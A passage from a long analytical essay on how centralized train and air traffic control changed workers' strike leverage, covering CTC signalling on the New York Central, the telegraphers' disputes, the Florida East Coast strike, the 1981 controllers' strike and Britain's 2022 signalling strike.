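The system cost $539,200, of which $84,200 went on changes to the track. Average freight speed rose 36%, from 8.7 to 11.8 miles per hour. The trains were hardly any heavier, but because they moved faster, the railway carried 39% more ton-miles for every hour a train was running. Brinkworth wrote to a dispatcher at Fostoria who had been there from the start to ask how things were going. The dispatcher replied that they had recently had 55 trains in one day and that he had "noticed no excitement about it".

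Brinkworth puts the return on the investment at about 24% a year after interest. *Economics of Modern Signaling* gives the saving in operators' wages as $26,950 a year, or 5% of the cost. Wages therefore account for roughly a fifth of the return, and most of the rest presumably came from moving the same coal in less time. The article also gives $2,000,000 as the price of the second track that CTC made unnecessary on 40 miles of the Toledo & Ohio Central, apparently this same stretch under a subsidiary's name. With a second track at that price, the New York Central would probably have bought the machine even if it had had to keep every operator.

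Neither source says how many operators lost their jobs, but figures from other lines allow an estimate. On 37 miles of the Wabash, CTC eliminated eight operators' jobs and saved $14,000 a year, or $1,750 per job. At the same wage, the New York Central's saving would have paid about fifteen operators. The Peoria & Pekin Union, a short line in Illinois, saved rather less per job, which would imply nearly twenty. Fifteen seems about right, since the Missouri Pacific cut fourteen operators and three interlockings on 43 miles between Kansas City and Atchison.

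If each office had three eight-hour shifts, fifteen operators would have staffed five offices, roughly one every eight miles. A train crossing the whole stretch would then have needed five operators and a dispatcher, as well as its own crew. If the operators and dispatcher each decide independently and are 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all six do is about 53%. With only the dispatcher left, it is 90%. These probabilities are made up, but the drop from six people to one is large whatever values are used.

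### The dispatcher's new position

Some of the operators' leverage passed to the dispatcher. Under train orders, scheduled trains could still follow the timetable if the dispatcher walked out, at least until one of them ran late. On a CTC line, the timetable does not give any train the right to move. The signal levers at Las Vegas normally rested in the position that held every controlled signal at stop, so if the dispatcher left, each train would run to the next controlled signal and wait there.

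The machine should also have made dispatchers easier to replace. At Las Vegas a seated dispatcher could reach every lever, and *Centralized Traffic Control* describes the work as "phenomenally simplified" compared with issuing train orders. The text is close to an advertisement, however. Wartime traffic was so heavy that the Union Pacific put two people on each shift, though it expected one to be enough in normal times. A manager who took over the panel would still have needed to know the gradients, the engines and the crews. But it must be easier to train a few managers for one desk than to find fifteen spare telegraphers, which helps to explain how the Florida East Coast Railway could run trains through a strike in the 1960s.

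If General Krymov had been moving troops on a line like this, and his side had controlled the Fostoria machine, he would have known where the trains were. He would have had to frighten one dispatcher into helping him, rather than half a dozen people spread over forty miles. He would still have needed locomotive crews and an unbroken track. Workers could have taken the points apart, as they did at Vyritsa, and a missing rail would have turned the signals red. But fewer railway staff with the skill to do this, or to repair the damage, would have lived beside the line.

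### The telegraphers ask for a veto

The people who lost these jobs belonged to the Order of Railroad Telegraphers, a union that also represented station agents and the levermen in signal towers. It had 78,000 members in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1922, 63,000 in 1929 and about 40,000 by the start of the Second World War.

CTC was not widespread enough to explain this decline. About six years after Fostoria, it covered only a little over 920 miles of American railway, according to *Economics of Modern Signaling*. If it had eliminated as many jobs per mile everywhere as it did on the Wabash or the New York Central, the total would have been between 200 and 350. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of forty to explain even the fall in membership up to 1929. CTC spread much further during and after the war, but by then the telegraphers had a bigger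 problem, because the railways were losing local traffic to lorries and cars and wanted fewer stations.

The conflict reached a crisis on the Chicago and North Western, which had about 10,000 miles of line in the Midwest. Its stations were close enough together that a nineteenth-century farmer could deliver a wagonload of grain and get home the same day. The company complained that by the 1950s, agents at many of them had less than an hour's work in an eight-hour day. In 1957 it asked four states for permission to put two or more stations under a single agent. That December, the union demanded a rule barring the company from eliminating any existing position "except by agreement between the carrier and the organization".

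The company refused to bargain over the rule and went to court when the union called a strike for August 1958. A federal appeals court eventually banned the strike permanently because it thought the union was trying to take over decisions that belonged to management.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order of Railroad Telegraphers v. Chicago & North Western Railway Co* (1960) lifted the ban on the strike. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 forbids federal courts to stop strikes that grow out of a labour dispute. The company argued that this was not a labour dispute, because only the state regulators could decide whether a station should close. Justice Hugo Black replied that the Act plainly covered it, because the union wanted to change its contract and the change concerned its members' jobs. He wrote that it was "too late now to argue that employees can have no collective voice" in such matters.

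The telegraphers had won the right to strike for a veto, but they still had to get the railway to agree to one. Talks failed, and they called another strike for April 1962. The National Mediation Board, the federal agency that had tried to settle the dispute, judged that it threatened to deprive part of the country of essential transport. President Kennedy then appointed an emergency board, a panel that investigates a railway dispute while the law keeps both sides from acting. Telegraphers were only about 7% of the company's staff, so officials evidently believed that a small group could still close a large railway, either by staying at home or because other unions wouldn't cross its picket lines.

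Emergency Board No. 147's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962) opposed the veto. The board accepted that the union did not want to freeze every job, but thought the rule would preserve some jobs only to pay the people doing them. It was more sympathetic to the workers over how the company had treated them. In one state, the company had given many agents, some with long service, less than two hours' notice of exactly when their jobs would end. The board recommended proper notice, moving expenses and several years of income protection.

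In August 1962 Emergency Board No. 148 reached much the same conclusion, in its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1962), about an identical demand on the New York Central, which had started CTC. The board objected that nobody could appeal if the union said no. It proposed 90 days' notice before any job was cut and similar payments for those affected.

The North Western's telegraphers went on strike later that year. In October another board appointed by Kennedy again refused them a veto over job cuts, so the company could still decide which jobs to abolish. But the telegraphers had used their leverage to get compensation, and the board ordered the company to give 90 days' notice and to pay those it laid off 60% of their salary for up to five years.

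### Which jobs the machine took

The evidence from these disputes makes it possible to separate the jobs that CTC removed from those that went when stations closed or merged.

| Railway | Jobs removed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| New York Central, 40 miles, 1927 | About 15 (estimate) | CTC |
| Wabash, 37 miles | 8 | CTC |
| Missouri Pacific, 43 miles | 14 | CTC, including three interlockings |
| Southern Pacific, plans in 1961 | About 60 | CTC |
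| Chicago and North Western, to October 1961 | At least 270 | One agent for two or more stations |
| New York Central, 1950 to 1961 | Almost 2,300 (union figure) | Mostly station closures |

The North Western had CTC on only 1% of its track in 1962 and had no plans for more. Most of its other cuts came from automatic level crossings, automatic interlockings, withdrawn trains and unneeded telegraph work. On the New York Central, the union named station closures as the principal cause. The famous legal fight over the telegraphers' jobs was therefore mostly about jobs lost because lorries took the freight, and had little to do with the machine at Fostoria.

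Emergency Board No. 148 noted that the union had not opposed the introduction of CTC. In October 1961 the union had signed an agreement with the Southern Pacific that came closer to a veto over job cuts than anything the emergency boards would recommend. The company could not abolish more than 2% of telegraphers' positions a year, or close more than five station agencies without the union's consent. But the 2% limit did not apply to jobs that CTC replaced. The company had already authorised installations that would remove about fourteen positions and was considering others that might remove 40 to 50 more, out of roughly 950.

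This agreement was probably a good bargain for members' livelihoods, since far more of them worked in stations than on lines about to get CTC, but it was a poor way to protect their power to stop trains. It left unprotected the jobs of operators who passed orders to main-line trains and could hold up the whole railway, while an agent with an hour's work a day on a branch line could delay only a few wagons. Probably no one in the negotiations saw it in these terms, because the union's purpose was to keep its members in work.

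CTC was too expensive to justify on quieter lines, where train orders lasted for decades until radio replaced them. By the 1970s a dispatcher could speak directly to a crew, which made the station operator unnecessary even where there were no signals to control. The Order of Railroad Telegraphers had changed its name in 1965, and in 1969 the union, with about 30,000 members left, merged into a union of railway and airline clerks.

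### Today's dispatching centres

Once nobody had to hand paper to a passing train, the dispatcher could work almost anywhere. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, requires railways to dispatch American trains from inside the United States unless it grants them a waiver (FRA, 2001).

The large freight railways have gathered their dispatchers into a few places. BNSF, which operates mainly in the western states, has dispatchers at three locations in Texas and California, with most in Fort Worth. Each dispatcher's territory covers from 12 miles to more than 1,000. Norfolk Southern, whose network runs to 19,500 miles, advertises a post in Atlanta in *Train Dispatcher (Atlanta, GA)* (2026). Not every railway has centralized its dispatchers as much. A forum post from about 2017, *How many dispatch centers would a large railroad like CSX have?*, lists eight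 cities for CSX, although that number may well have changed since.

A national total is harder to give, because the Federal Railroad Administration counts railways rather than control rooms. Its paperwork estimate for *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024), a rule on dispatchers' qualifications, covers 203 railways. About 140 of these are small companies with a dispatching function, and some small railways hire contractors who dispatch for several railways. There are therefore probably fewer than 203 centres, with a handful of them controlling most long-distance freight.

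The number of dispatchers is also an estimate. In the same document, the FRA expects railways to designate 522 certified dispatchers a year. This seems to be an average over three years, which would imply about 1,600 in all. The Association of American Railroads' *Certification of Dispatchers* (2026), a joint comment to the regulator from four railway associations, cites an earlier estimate by two of them that monitoring would take about four hours a year for each dispatcher and 10,920 hours in total. That implies about 2,730 dispatchers, not counting contractors. Even this higher figure is less than two and a half times the number of telegraphers on the Chicago and North Western alone in 1961.

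These people have more control over each train than the dispatcher at Fostoria did. Amit Bose, then head of the FRA, told the Associated Press that dispatchers play a key role in operating Positive Train Control (Fortune, 2024). This system, now in use on about 58,000 route miles, can brake a train automatically to prevent a collision or keep it from running through wrongly set points. A driver held at gunpoint could once have passed a red signal. If the system is working, the train should now stop, unless someone on board knows how to disable it.

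Dispatchers' leverage in a dispute depends largely on how quickly a railway could replace them. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration described their work as cognitively complex, because they have to combine timetables, screens and radio calls while guessing where each train will be in an hour. It also found that high turnover had left the workforce less experienced. The agency's certification rule would have made dispatchers harder to replace, since only someone with a certificate and a qualification for the particular territory could have done the job. In May 2026 the agency proposed to scrap the rule. The industry agrees, on the grounds that certification would cost about $5.4 million over ten years and bring measurable benefits of only $0.6 million. The debate does not seem to have been about strikes, but without the rule a railway could more easily have managers fill in for dispatchers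 during one.

A railway can also lose the people who know how to run it when it moves a control centre. When Norfolk Southern centralized its dispatching in 2018, nearly a third of its dispatchers left the workforce, according to the dispatchers' union, the American Train Dispatchers Association. The union at first opposed Union Pacific's plan to take over Norfolk Southern, partly because it expected the dispatching jobs in Atlanta to move to Omaha.

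The dispatchers' union changed its mind in March 2026, after Union Pacific offered better terms than the telegraphers had received. According to Progressive Railroading's *UP, dispatchers union reach post-merger job security pact* (2026), if regulators approve the merger, the company may not lay off any of Norfolk Southern's dispatchers because of the merger or automation. It must also wait five years before moving them out of Atlanta, and then give 270 days' notice. In return, the union endorsed the merger. The dispatchers got this without a strike, at a time when the company wanted their public support. Like the payments of 1962, though, the guarantee seems to protect the people who hold the jobs now rather than the jobs themselves. Union Pacific could presumably still use software to do a dispatcher's work after that dispatcher retires.

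## Strikes in which managers kept traffic moving: Florida's railway and US air traffic control

A strike by workers with positional power fails if somebody else can do their jobs. Employers usually turn first to supervisors, because many once did the work, most are outside the strikers' union, and all are already on the payroll. There are rarely enough supervisors to run a normal service, so the employer cuts the service to what they can handle and, if the strike goes on, hires and trains permanent replacements. In Britain's 2022 rail strikes, managers worked the signals for a reduced service, but permanent replacements were not hired. The Florida East Coast Railway, from 1963, and the US federal government, from 1981, both cut service and hired permanent replacements.

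### Eleven unions walk out in Florida

The Florida East Coast Railway had 572 miles of line, mostly along the coast between Jacksonville and Miami. In 1961 eleven unions demanded that nearly every large American railway raise pay by 25 cents an hour and give six months' notice of layoffs. The unions represented workers who did not crew the trains, such as signalmen, telegraphers, track workers and clerks. In June 1962 they settled for about 10 cents and five days' notice. Of the large railways facing the demand, only the Florida East Coast refused to sign.

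The company said it could not afford the raise. Emergency Board No. 157's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963), from another of Kennedy's panels, puts the cost up to May 1963 at about $331,000 under the unions' terms and about $170,000 under the company's own offer. After September 1963, however, the company's offer would have paid more per hour. The board suspected that the real objection was to national bargaining, which the company thought ignored the problems of individual railways.

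The unions struck on 23 January 1963. Most train crews belonged to other unions but refused to cross the picket lines, and all traffic stopped. Sources disagree about the number of strikers. The board counted about 1,300 non-operating staff. Altman's history of the strike, *In the Public Interest?*, gives 1,640, and Progressive Railroading's *Nine years later* (2023), which reprints a 1972 report, gives about 2,000. The higher figures presumably include some or all of the train crews.

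On 3 February, eleven days after the walkout, supervisors ran a freight train out of a yard in Jacksonville. By November the company had hired 417 replacements and taken back 76 strikers, and its roughly 250 supervisors were doing at least some of the strikers' work. Even if all of them had worked full time in non-operating jobs, they would have equalled only 57% of the old non-operating workforce. Yet the company claimed to be loading at least as many freight cars as a year earlier. Reason's *Spotlight* (1977), an admiring profile of the railway's president, Winfred Thornton, puts business at about 90% of its pre-strike level.

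### What the replacements were allowed to do

American law gave the company considerable freedom to keep operating during the strike. The Railway Labor Act requires both sides to go through a long process of negotiation and mediation, but it does not force them to accept arbitration. Once the process is over, the union may strike and the railway may try to run without the strikers. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a railway also owes the public reasonable efforts to keep running during a strike.

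It was harder to decide whether the replacements had to work under the strikers' contract. The company had used its own terms from the first day of the restart. In *Florida East Coast Railway Company v. Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen* (1964), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the company could not simply discard the old agreement, but could depart from it where this was reasonably necessary to keep trains running.

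A district judge then ruled on each of the company's requests. The judge allowed it to take on more apprentices than the contract permitted, contract out certain work, and put supervisors into specified jobs when trained staff were unavailable, but not to ignore the boundaries between crafts altogether or use supervisors wherever it liked. Both sides appealed, and in 1966 the Supreme Court upheld the judge's approach, provided that courts read "reasonably necessary" strictly. Justice Byron White dissented. He thought the ruling came "very close to a judgment that there shall be no strikes" in transport, since a court would now relax the contract whenever a strike began to work.

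The biggest change was in the size of train crews. Thornton told Reason that a freight train from Jacksonville to Miami had needed three five-man crews in 1960, and that by 1977 two men took it the whole way. Under the old rules, 100 miles counted as a full day's work, so a longer run meant either a change of crew or extra pay.

On the same assumptions as the Fostoria estimate, the chance that all fifteen people cooperate is about 21%, compared with 81% for two people. The Florida East Coast cut more people from the train than CTC had cut from the lineside in Ohio, mostly by changing the work rules. Diesel locomotives had already made the fireman unnecessary, but other railways also had diesels and still used much larger crews.

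### How much the signalling helped

The best evidence that CTC did not make the restart possible comes from a derailment at Cocoa Junction, 153 miles south of Jacksonville, in December 1957. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Railroad Accident Investigation* (1958) describes the main line there as double track, worked by timetable, train orders and automatic block signals. The points at the junction had a hand-operated switch stand beside the track.

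That was one location, five years before the strike, so it does not rule out CTC elsewhere on the line. But even without CTC, the older equipment would have helped the supervisors. On double track they did not have to arrange where opposing trains would meet, and the automatic signals needed no operators. The last open telegraph office before Cocoa Junction was almost 18 miles back, at Titusville, which suggests there were few offices to staff. Without passenger trains to overtake the freight, the supervisors would also have had fewer orders to send.

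They may have had experienced help with those orders. The eleven unions on strike did not include a dispatchers' union, so some of the people who planned the train movements could have kept working.

The signals and track still needed maintenance, and during the strike the company had fewer people to do it. The day before the derailment, two crews reported a red signal with no train in the block. A maintainer found that the points were slightly out of adjustment, and a track gang had to correct them. In July 1963 Florida's utilities commission concluded that the company had neglected its track, switches, signals and rolling stock, and had disregarded standards of safe operation. The strikers' absence was therefore affecting the railway, but too slowly to stop the trains.

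Much of the automation the railway became known for came later. *The Little Railroad That Could* (Young, 1992), another sympathetic account, describes automatic detectors every 20 miles that check passing trains for overheated bearings and dragging equipment. Railfan & Railroad reports that the company eventually reduced its main line to single track, and that CTC now controls all of it. Railway Gazette International's *How FEC Runs Short Trains at a Profit* (1977) lists the escape from work rules and heavy investment in automation among the reasons for the company's success. The automation seems to have been more a result of the strike than a help to the company during it.

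### An owner who could wait

The company had almost broken even in 1962, counting income from its other properties. By the end of October 1963 its accumulated deficit had grown by nearly $1.2 million, more than seven times the gap between the two sides' terms up to May. The company also estimated that it had lost mail business worth $1.2 million a year and rock traffic worth another $650,000 a year, which had moved to barges.

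The Florida East Coast was under less pressure from creditors to settle than most companies in its position would have been, because the estate of Alfred I. du Pont owned most of its shares and also most of its mortgage bonds, directly or through a papermaking company. The railway was paying no interest on its second mortgage bonds, but the estate was the main loser. Edward Ball, a trustee of the estate, chaired the railway's board and had no intention of giving in.

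The company also chose which services to restore, and it left out passenger trains, saying that vandalism made them unsafe. The fear was reasonable, but leaving them out also suited the company, because they had been losing money for years. The state eventually ordered the company to restore them. They returned in August 1965, with a warning that passengers travelled at their own risk, and last ran in July 1968.

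Replacing strikers with supervisors worked in Florida mainly because the law allowed it and the owner could pay for the time it took. Smaller crews made it cheaper and meant the company had to find fewer people. The signalling probably helped a little.

### Dynamite and the moon rocket

Some strikers and their supporters tried to stop the trains by force. According to Time, some 200 acts of sabotage in the first thirteen months derailed 82 freight cars, burned a station and a bridge, blew up another bridge and caused $1.25 million of damage. One explosion near Miami sent 27 cars down an embankment into a stream. Three hours later, another destroyed the railway's only wreck-clearing derrick in southern Florida. Near Titusville, four boys found 45 sticks of dynamite wired to the main line and dismantled them minutes before a 70-car freight train came through. Young reports no deaths or serious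 injuries.

The saboteurs at Vyritsa in 1917 had needed to hold up a few trains for two days. The damage in Florida was far greater, but the railway could repair its track and carry on, because a two-day delay to a load of fruit or building stone did not decide the strike. Sabotage also brought in the FBI. When President Johnson came to Florida to speak in February 1964, explosions hit two trains within 100 miles of him, and arrests of union men followed.

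Pickets had more effect at Cape Kennedy, where the railway had a contract to deliver construction materials to NASA. On 10 February 1964 the strikers put pickets at every entrance. Time reports that 3,500 construction workers refused to cross, which closed 30 projects worth $200 million, including the site for assembling the Saturn moon rocket. The construction workers went back after two days, when a court ordered the pickets to leave. In June the track workers' union tried again, and about 4,000 of 4,500 construction workers stayed away, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. NASA responded by making the railway's staff and suppliers use a single gate and confining the pickets to it, and a judge banned the picketing.

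Although the telegraphers and track workers could no longer stop freight trains, they halted much of the American space programme for a few days, because NASA's builders respected their picket line and the railway company could not replace them. The strikers' leverage now depended on other people respecting the picket line, and a court could take that leverage away much more quickly than a railway could train a signalman.

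### Washington's advice and the strike's three endings

The federal government wanted the strike over but had little power to end it. In April and May 1963, the Secretary of Labor asked both sides to accept arbitration. The unions, which had refused this before the strike, now agreed, but the company still refused. In September Kennedy ordered an inquiry, which found that the strike was harming defence and space work. In *Letter to Secretary Wirtz on the Florida East Coast Railway Dispute*, Kennedy (1963) again urged the two sides to negotiate, and to consider binding arbitration if that failed.

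The emergency board reported in December. It recommended that the company pay the national increase and fill its jobs by seniority, which would have put most replacements out of work. In return, the unions would give up their claim to back pay. Thornton had already said that the only emergency was that the unions had lost. The recommendations were not binding, and the company ignored the main ones.

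Sources give different dates for the end of the strike. Stoesen (1973), in *Road from Receivership*, gives December 1971, when the eleven unions settled for $1.5 million in damages plus pay rises. By then about 900 strikers had returned to work, and about 1,000 of the other 1,100 had found different jobs. Altman says that the strike lasted until late 1974, and Young gives December 1974 for the non-operating unions. The three-year gap is hard to explain, though individual unions may have taken that long to sign new contracts.

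The train crews' unions had a separate dispute over working conditions. A lawyer in a related case told the U.S. Supreme Court that three of them had begun their own strike in April 1966. Young dates the end of the train crews' strikes to May 1977, so the strike lasted more than fourteen years if both disputes are counted. For most practical purposes, the company had won by the autumn of 1963.

### The air traffic controllers in 1981

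Air traffic controllers looked much harder to replace than clerks or track workers. Training one took years, and a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Like a train dispatcher, a controller decides which traffic may move and when, but an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as a train can.

The controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, wanted a large pay rise, a 32-hour week and better pensions. Federal law banned them from striking, but about 13,000 walked out on 3 August 1981. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and the government dismissed more than 11,000 others, roughly 70% of the workforce. In October it also took away the union's right to represent controllers.

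Airlines cancelled about 7,000 flights on the first day, roughly half the normal daily total. Within days the system was handling 70% to 80% of normal airline traffic. About 3,000 supervisors worked alongside some 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 from the armed forces. Together, these fewer than 6,000 people handled most of the traffic normally handled by almost three times as many.

They did this partly by working very long weeks, but the FAA had also reduced the work. Under a strike plan prepared well in advance, it told airlines to cut their schedules by up to half in the busiest hours at 22 major airports. Controllers kept aircraft further apart and held them on the ground when the airspace ahead was full. The agency also restricted private flying and closed dozens of small control towers.

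The limits on busy hours probably mattered most. A control room needs enough people for its busiest hour, even if several have little to do at other times. Moving flights from the morning rush to midday lets a smaller staff handle almost as many in a day. Railways can do something similar by running fewer trains at the same speed and spacing them evenly.

Canadian controllers supported the strikers by refusing for about two days to handle flights to or from the United States, which disrupted transatlantic traffic. As at Cape Kennedy, the employer could replace its own staff but not other employers' workers who supported the strike, and again the support was short-lived.

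The government at first expected to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but overall staffing took closer to ten years to recover. Limits on flights at some airports also lasted longer than the expected two years. Many recruits failed their training, and those who passed had few experienced colleagues to learn from. In 1987 the new workforce voted to form another union. The ban on rehiring the strikers lasted until 1993.

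### How many replacements, and how little service

The two employers began with similar reserves of supervisors. The Florida East Coast had about one for every five non-operating staff, and the FAA had roughly one for every four strikers. But the railway could add workers faster. It found over 400 people in ten months, many for jobs that a new employee could learn fairly quickly. The FAA could hire thousands of applicants but had to wait years for them to qualify, so its supervisors and military controllers had to fill in for much longer.

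Both employers could also run a reduced service without bearing all the harm themselves. In Florida, shippers could no longer send small consignments and passengers had no trains, while the du Pont estate covered the company's losses. In the 1981 air traffic control strike, airlines and travellers bore most of the harm. The government had also made that strike a test of the law, so it was prepared to accept disruption that might have forced a private company to settle.

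A railway with many commuters has less freedom to choose which services to drop, and so does someone trying to take power. Even with a friendly legal system and supervisors who knew the line, the Florida East Coast needed eleven days to run its first train, while Kapp's government lasted only five days. The FAA was much faster because its replacements were already in or near the control rooms and had a plan. But those supervisors were helping their lawful employer, and might well have refused to help someone who had just overthrown that employer.

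Small groups of central controllers therefore have the least leverage where many managers have recently done the same job and the public will tolerate reduced service for months. They have the most where the managers have never worked as controllers, or did so on equipment that no longer exists. Centralization means an employer needs fewer replacement controllers, but each one has to know a larger territory and a more complicated system.

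A staff shortage now gives American air traffic controllers more leverage. In 2025 the FAA had about 10,800 fully certified controllers, some 3,000 fewer than it wanted, and many were already working six-day weeks. In a strike, the FAA couldn't ask those still working for much more overtime, and it would have fewer spare people to move between centres.

The effect has also appeared without a strike. On 25 January 2019, during a government shutdown, about ten controllers who had gone unpaid for weeks stayed away from two control centres. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and delays spread along the east coast. President Trump agreed to reopen the government that day, though he was also under other pressure to do so. During another shutdown, in November 2025, absences led the FAA to order airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports, by 4% at first and then by 6%.

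Controllers still can't legally strike, and their union did not call for these absences. The shortage has made controllers harder to replace, but it hasn't helped them act together. Railway dispatchers can strike, but only after the same long procedures that the Florida unions went through, which give a railway months to qualify its managers on each desk.

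## Britain's signal boxes, operating centres and the 2022 strike

British railway unions can strike much sooner. Once members have voted to strike, the union need only give two weeks' notice of the dates, as Fender explained in *Britain hit by biggest rail strike since 1990s* (2022). Network Rail therefore has to train substitute signallers before a dispute begins. How many it needs depends partly on the number of places from which it controls signals, which has been falling since the Second World War.

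### From 10,000 boxes to 12 centres

Victorian signallers moved points and signals with levers that worked only over short distances, so the railways built many signal boxes. Global Railway Review's *Network Rail’s operating strategy* (2013) puts the total at more than 10,000 in the 1900s, and Network Rail's *What happens to signal boxes when they retire?* (2020) gives about 10,000 for 1948, when British Railways took over the network. Many boxes later disappeared because their lines closed. Power boxes replaced others, and from the 1960s a signaller in a power box could pick the start and end of a train's route with two switches. One power box could cover a much wider area than a lever box. By 2012 only about 800 boxes were left, down from 4,000 in 1970, according to the trade website Railway Technology.

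In July 2011 Network Rail announced that 14 rail operating centres would replace nearly all of Britain's signal boxes, at a cost of £1.1 billion. It expected the change to take more than two decades and eventually to save £250 million a year. According to Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011), signallers at Didcot would control the line from London Paddington to Penzance, and those at York would control north-east England and the whole English part of the East Coast Main Line. By 2013 the plan had shrunk to 12 centres.

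Much of the saving was to come from employing fewer people, but sources differ on how many would remain. Railnews reported that the signalling workforce would fall by two-thirds, to 2,000. Network Rail Consulting's *Operations Development* gives a fall from 5,600 to fewer than 1,500 for "frontline operations", which may be a slightly different group of jobs. Either way, about 4,000 jobs would go. The main signallers' union, the National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers (RMT), said it would not accept compulsory redundancies, and asked for a shorter week, more leave and voluntary retirement at 55. Like the American telegraphers, it bargained for its members' livelihoods and doesn't seem to have asked Network Rail to keep the boxes.

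### Why the old boxes have lasted

Network Rail (2016) told MPs that it had about 680 signal boxes, down from about 850 five years earlier. That is 34 closures a year, compared with about 50 planned, and some of those boxes closed because a level crossing did. Few official totals have been published since. At the same rate, about 340 boxes would be left in late 2026, but the real number is probably higher because Network Rail had scheduled some of the bigger transfers for the late 2020s and 2030s. The move was unfinished in 2025, when ORR's *Safety strategy chapter 11 signalling* (2025) still listed it as something for the regulator to monitor.

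The main reason for the delay is that old signalling equipment often still works. Rail Engineer's *National Operating Strategy unveiled*, written soon after the Manchester centre opened in 2014, explains that Network Rail makes a separate business case for each route, weighing the remaining life of the equipment against the savings in staff and delays. Five boxes around Stockport, with lever frames from the 1880s, had years of life left, and a modern centre would hardly have improved the flow of trains there, so Network Rail put off their transfer until the late 2020s. At Shrewsbury, a signaller still works a 92-lever frame, and Network Rail told Railway Technology it had no plans to replace the box.

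Replacement is also expensive. RailUK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York* describes a £45 million project that moved the work of two nineteenth-century boxes to York and renewed six miles of signalling. At that price per box, replacing all 680 would cost about £15 billion. That total isn't fairly comparable with the £1.1 billion budget, because it includes the price of new signalling, but it shows why Network Rail prefers to wait until a line needs new signals before replacing its boxes.

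Network Rail also had to decide which new signals to buy. Railway Technology reports that it had meant to move a large number of signal boxes by 2017, but changed its plans to take account of European in-cab signalling. In-cab signalling has also been slow to arrive. Passenger trains on the East Coast Main Line first used it in 2026, between Welwyn and Hitchin, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026).

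Even after the last lever box closes, it will be difficult to staff a backup site if an operating centre has to shut suddenly. Engineers can connect the centre's controls to another building fairly easily, but Rail Engineer reports that it is harder to have qualified signallers ready there. ORR wants contingency plans that keep one failure from affecting a large area, and such plans need people who know the line as well as spare equipment.

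The consolidation had not reduced the workforce much by the time of the strike. *All the trains running during nationwide rail strike* (Calder, 2022) put the number of signallers at 5,000.

### Three days in June

The RMT called strikes for 21, 23 and 25 June 2022 over pay, jobs and conditions. About 40,000 workers at Network Rail and 13 train companies were involved. The union represents most kinds of railway worker but few drivers, so many drivers were available for work.

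In *Rail ‘strike day’ timetables outlined as passengers urged to plan ahead* (2022), Network Rail promised about 20% of normal services, on about half the network, between 07:30 and 18:30. Calder gives 4,500 trains out of the usual 20,000, or 22%. Walton's *UK Strike Day One* (2022) found that predictions of an 80% cut had been broadly accurate for passenger and freight services on the first day.

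Rail Business Daily (2022) reported that Network Rail had only enough contingency signallers and electrical control operators for one 12-hour shift. They needed half an hour to open the railway and half an hour to close it, which left 11 hours for trains. Long journeys had to finish before the shift ended, so the last train from London to Edinburgh left at two in the afternoon.

The strikes also disrupted the days between them. Signallers due to start a night shift on Tuesday were on strike, so few trains could run early on Wednesday. By striking on alternate days, the strikers lost three days' pay but disrupted the railway for most of a week.

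Network Rail warned that the strike would affect every train company, even those whose own staff were not in dispute, because Network Rail's signallers control trains across the whole country. At GTR, which normally carries more passengers than any other operator, the strike vote had failed to reach the legal threshold, yet only about one train in ten ran on its line between London and Brighton, according to Fender. ScotRail's staff weren't on strike either, but a shortage of staff, including signallers, limited trains in Scotland to the cross-border main lines and a few routes between and around Glasgow and Edinburgh, according to Network Rail's *Railway prepares for network-wide RMT strike* (2022).

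Jake Kelly, a Network Rail director, told MPs that during a strike each available train crew means roughly one more train. Signallers are "much more binary", he said, because a route needs every one of them from end to end (Transport Committee, *Minimum service levels for rail*, 2023). If Network Rail can fill only nine of the ten signalling posts between two cities, it can't run a through train.

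### Which lines opened

Most of the open lines led to London. They included the main lines from the capital to Bristol, Cardiff and Plymouth, to Southampton and Brighton, to Birmingham, Manchester and Glasgow, and to Leeds and Newcastle. The few others included Birmingham to Leeds and a route across the north from Liverpool. Large parts of Wales and Scotland had no trains.

A common explanation is that a few managers can staff a large control centre, but not hundreds of scattered boxes. The best evidence for this comes from the intercity operator Avanti West Coast, whose trains could run from London to Manchester but not stop at Stockport, Macclesfield, Stoke-on-Trent or Runcorn. Calder quotes Avanti as saying that a different signalling system on those parts of the line was "more resource-intensive to operate". Avanti didn't mention the lever boxes at Stockport, but they fit that description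 very well. The line to Manchester was important enough to open, but Network Rail apparently chose to avoid the part that needed a signaller every mile or so.

The number of signal boxes doesn't explain the closures in the Scottish Highlands and central Wales as well. Andy Savage, who runs the Railway Heritage Trust, told Railway Technology that virtually none of these rural lines have signal boxes any more. If only the number of boxes mattered, these lines should have been among the easiest to staff. But they carry few trains, so even a couple of substitute signallers would have kept more trains running elsewhere.

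Network Rail was probably trying to move as many people and as much important freight as it could with each substitute signaller. Kelly said the aim was to "maximise utility across the whole network". This explains both kinds of closure, since Stockport would have needed too many signallers and the Highlands would have carried too few passengers. It also makes the effect of centralization hard to isolate, because the busiest lines tend to get modern signalling first and would have had priority anyway.

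A large centre also needs more than a few managers. Rail Engineer expected up to 400 people to work at Manchester, including controllers from the train companies. The important number is how many signalling posts a route has, and a centre reduces it only because each signaller can cover more track. Software that sets routes automatically from the timetable can help signallers do this.

Posts are probably easier to fill when they are in one room, though. The Manchester centre had a simulator where signallers could learn the track layouts before taking over a live workstation. An experienced supervisor there can oversee several inexperienced colleagues, whereas a manager sent to a remote lever box works alone.

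Some freight got priority because Network Rail wanted to keep biomass moving to Drax power station and aviation fuel to Heathrow, which can't store enough to last through a long strike. Kelly thought this had been a success. A 20% service is bad for commuters, but it would have been ample for a commander moving troops by rail, as General Krymov was.

### The substitutes

Network Rail spoke of "thousands" of trained back-up staff across all roles, but gave no separate figure for signallers. The size of the normal workforce gives a rough estimate of how many substitutes it needed. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for rest days and holidays, so 5,000 signallers fill about 1,000 posts at a time. Opening half the network for one shift would therefore take about 500 substitutes, or fewer if Network Rail chose the half with the most modern signalling. The same people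 could work all three strike days.

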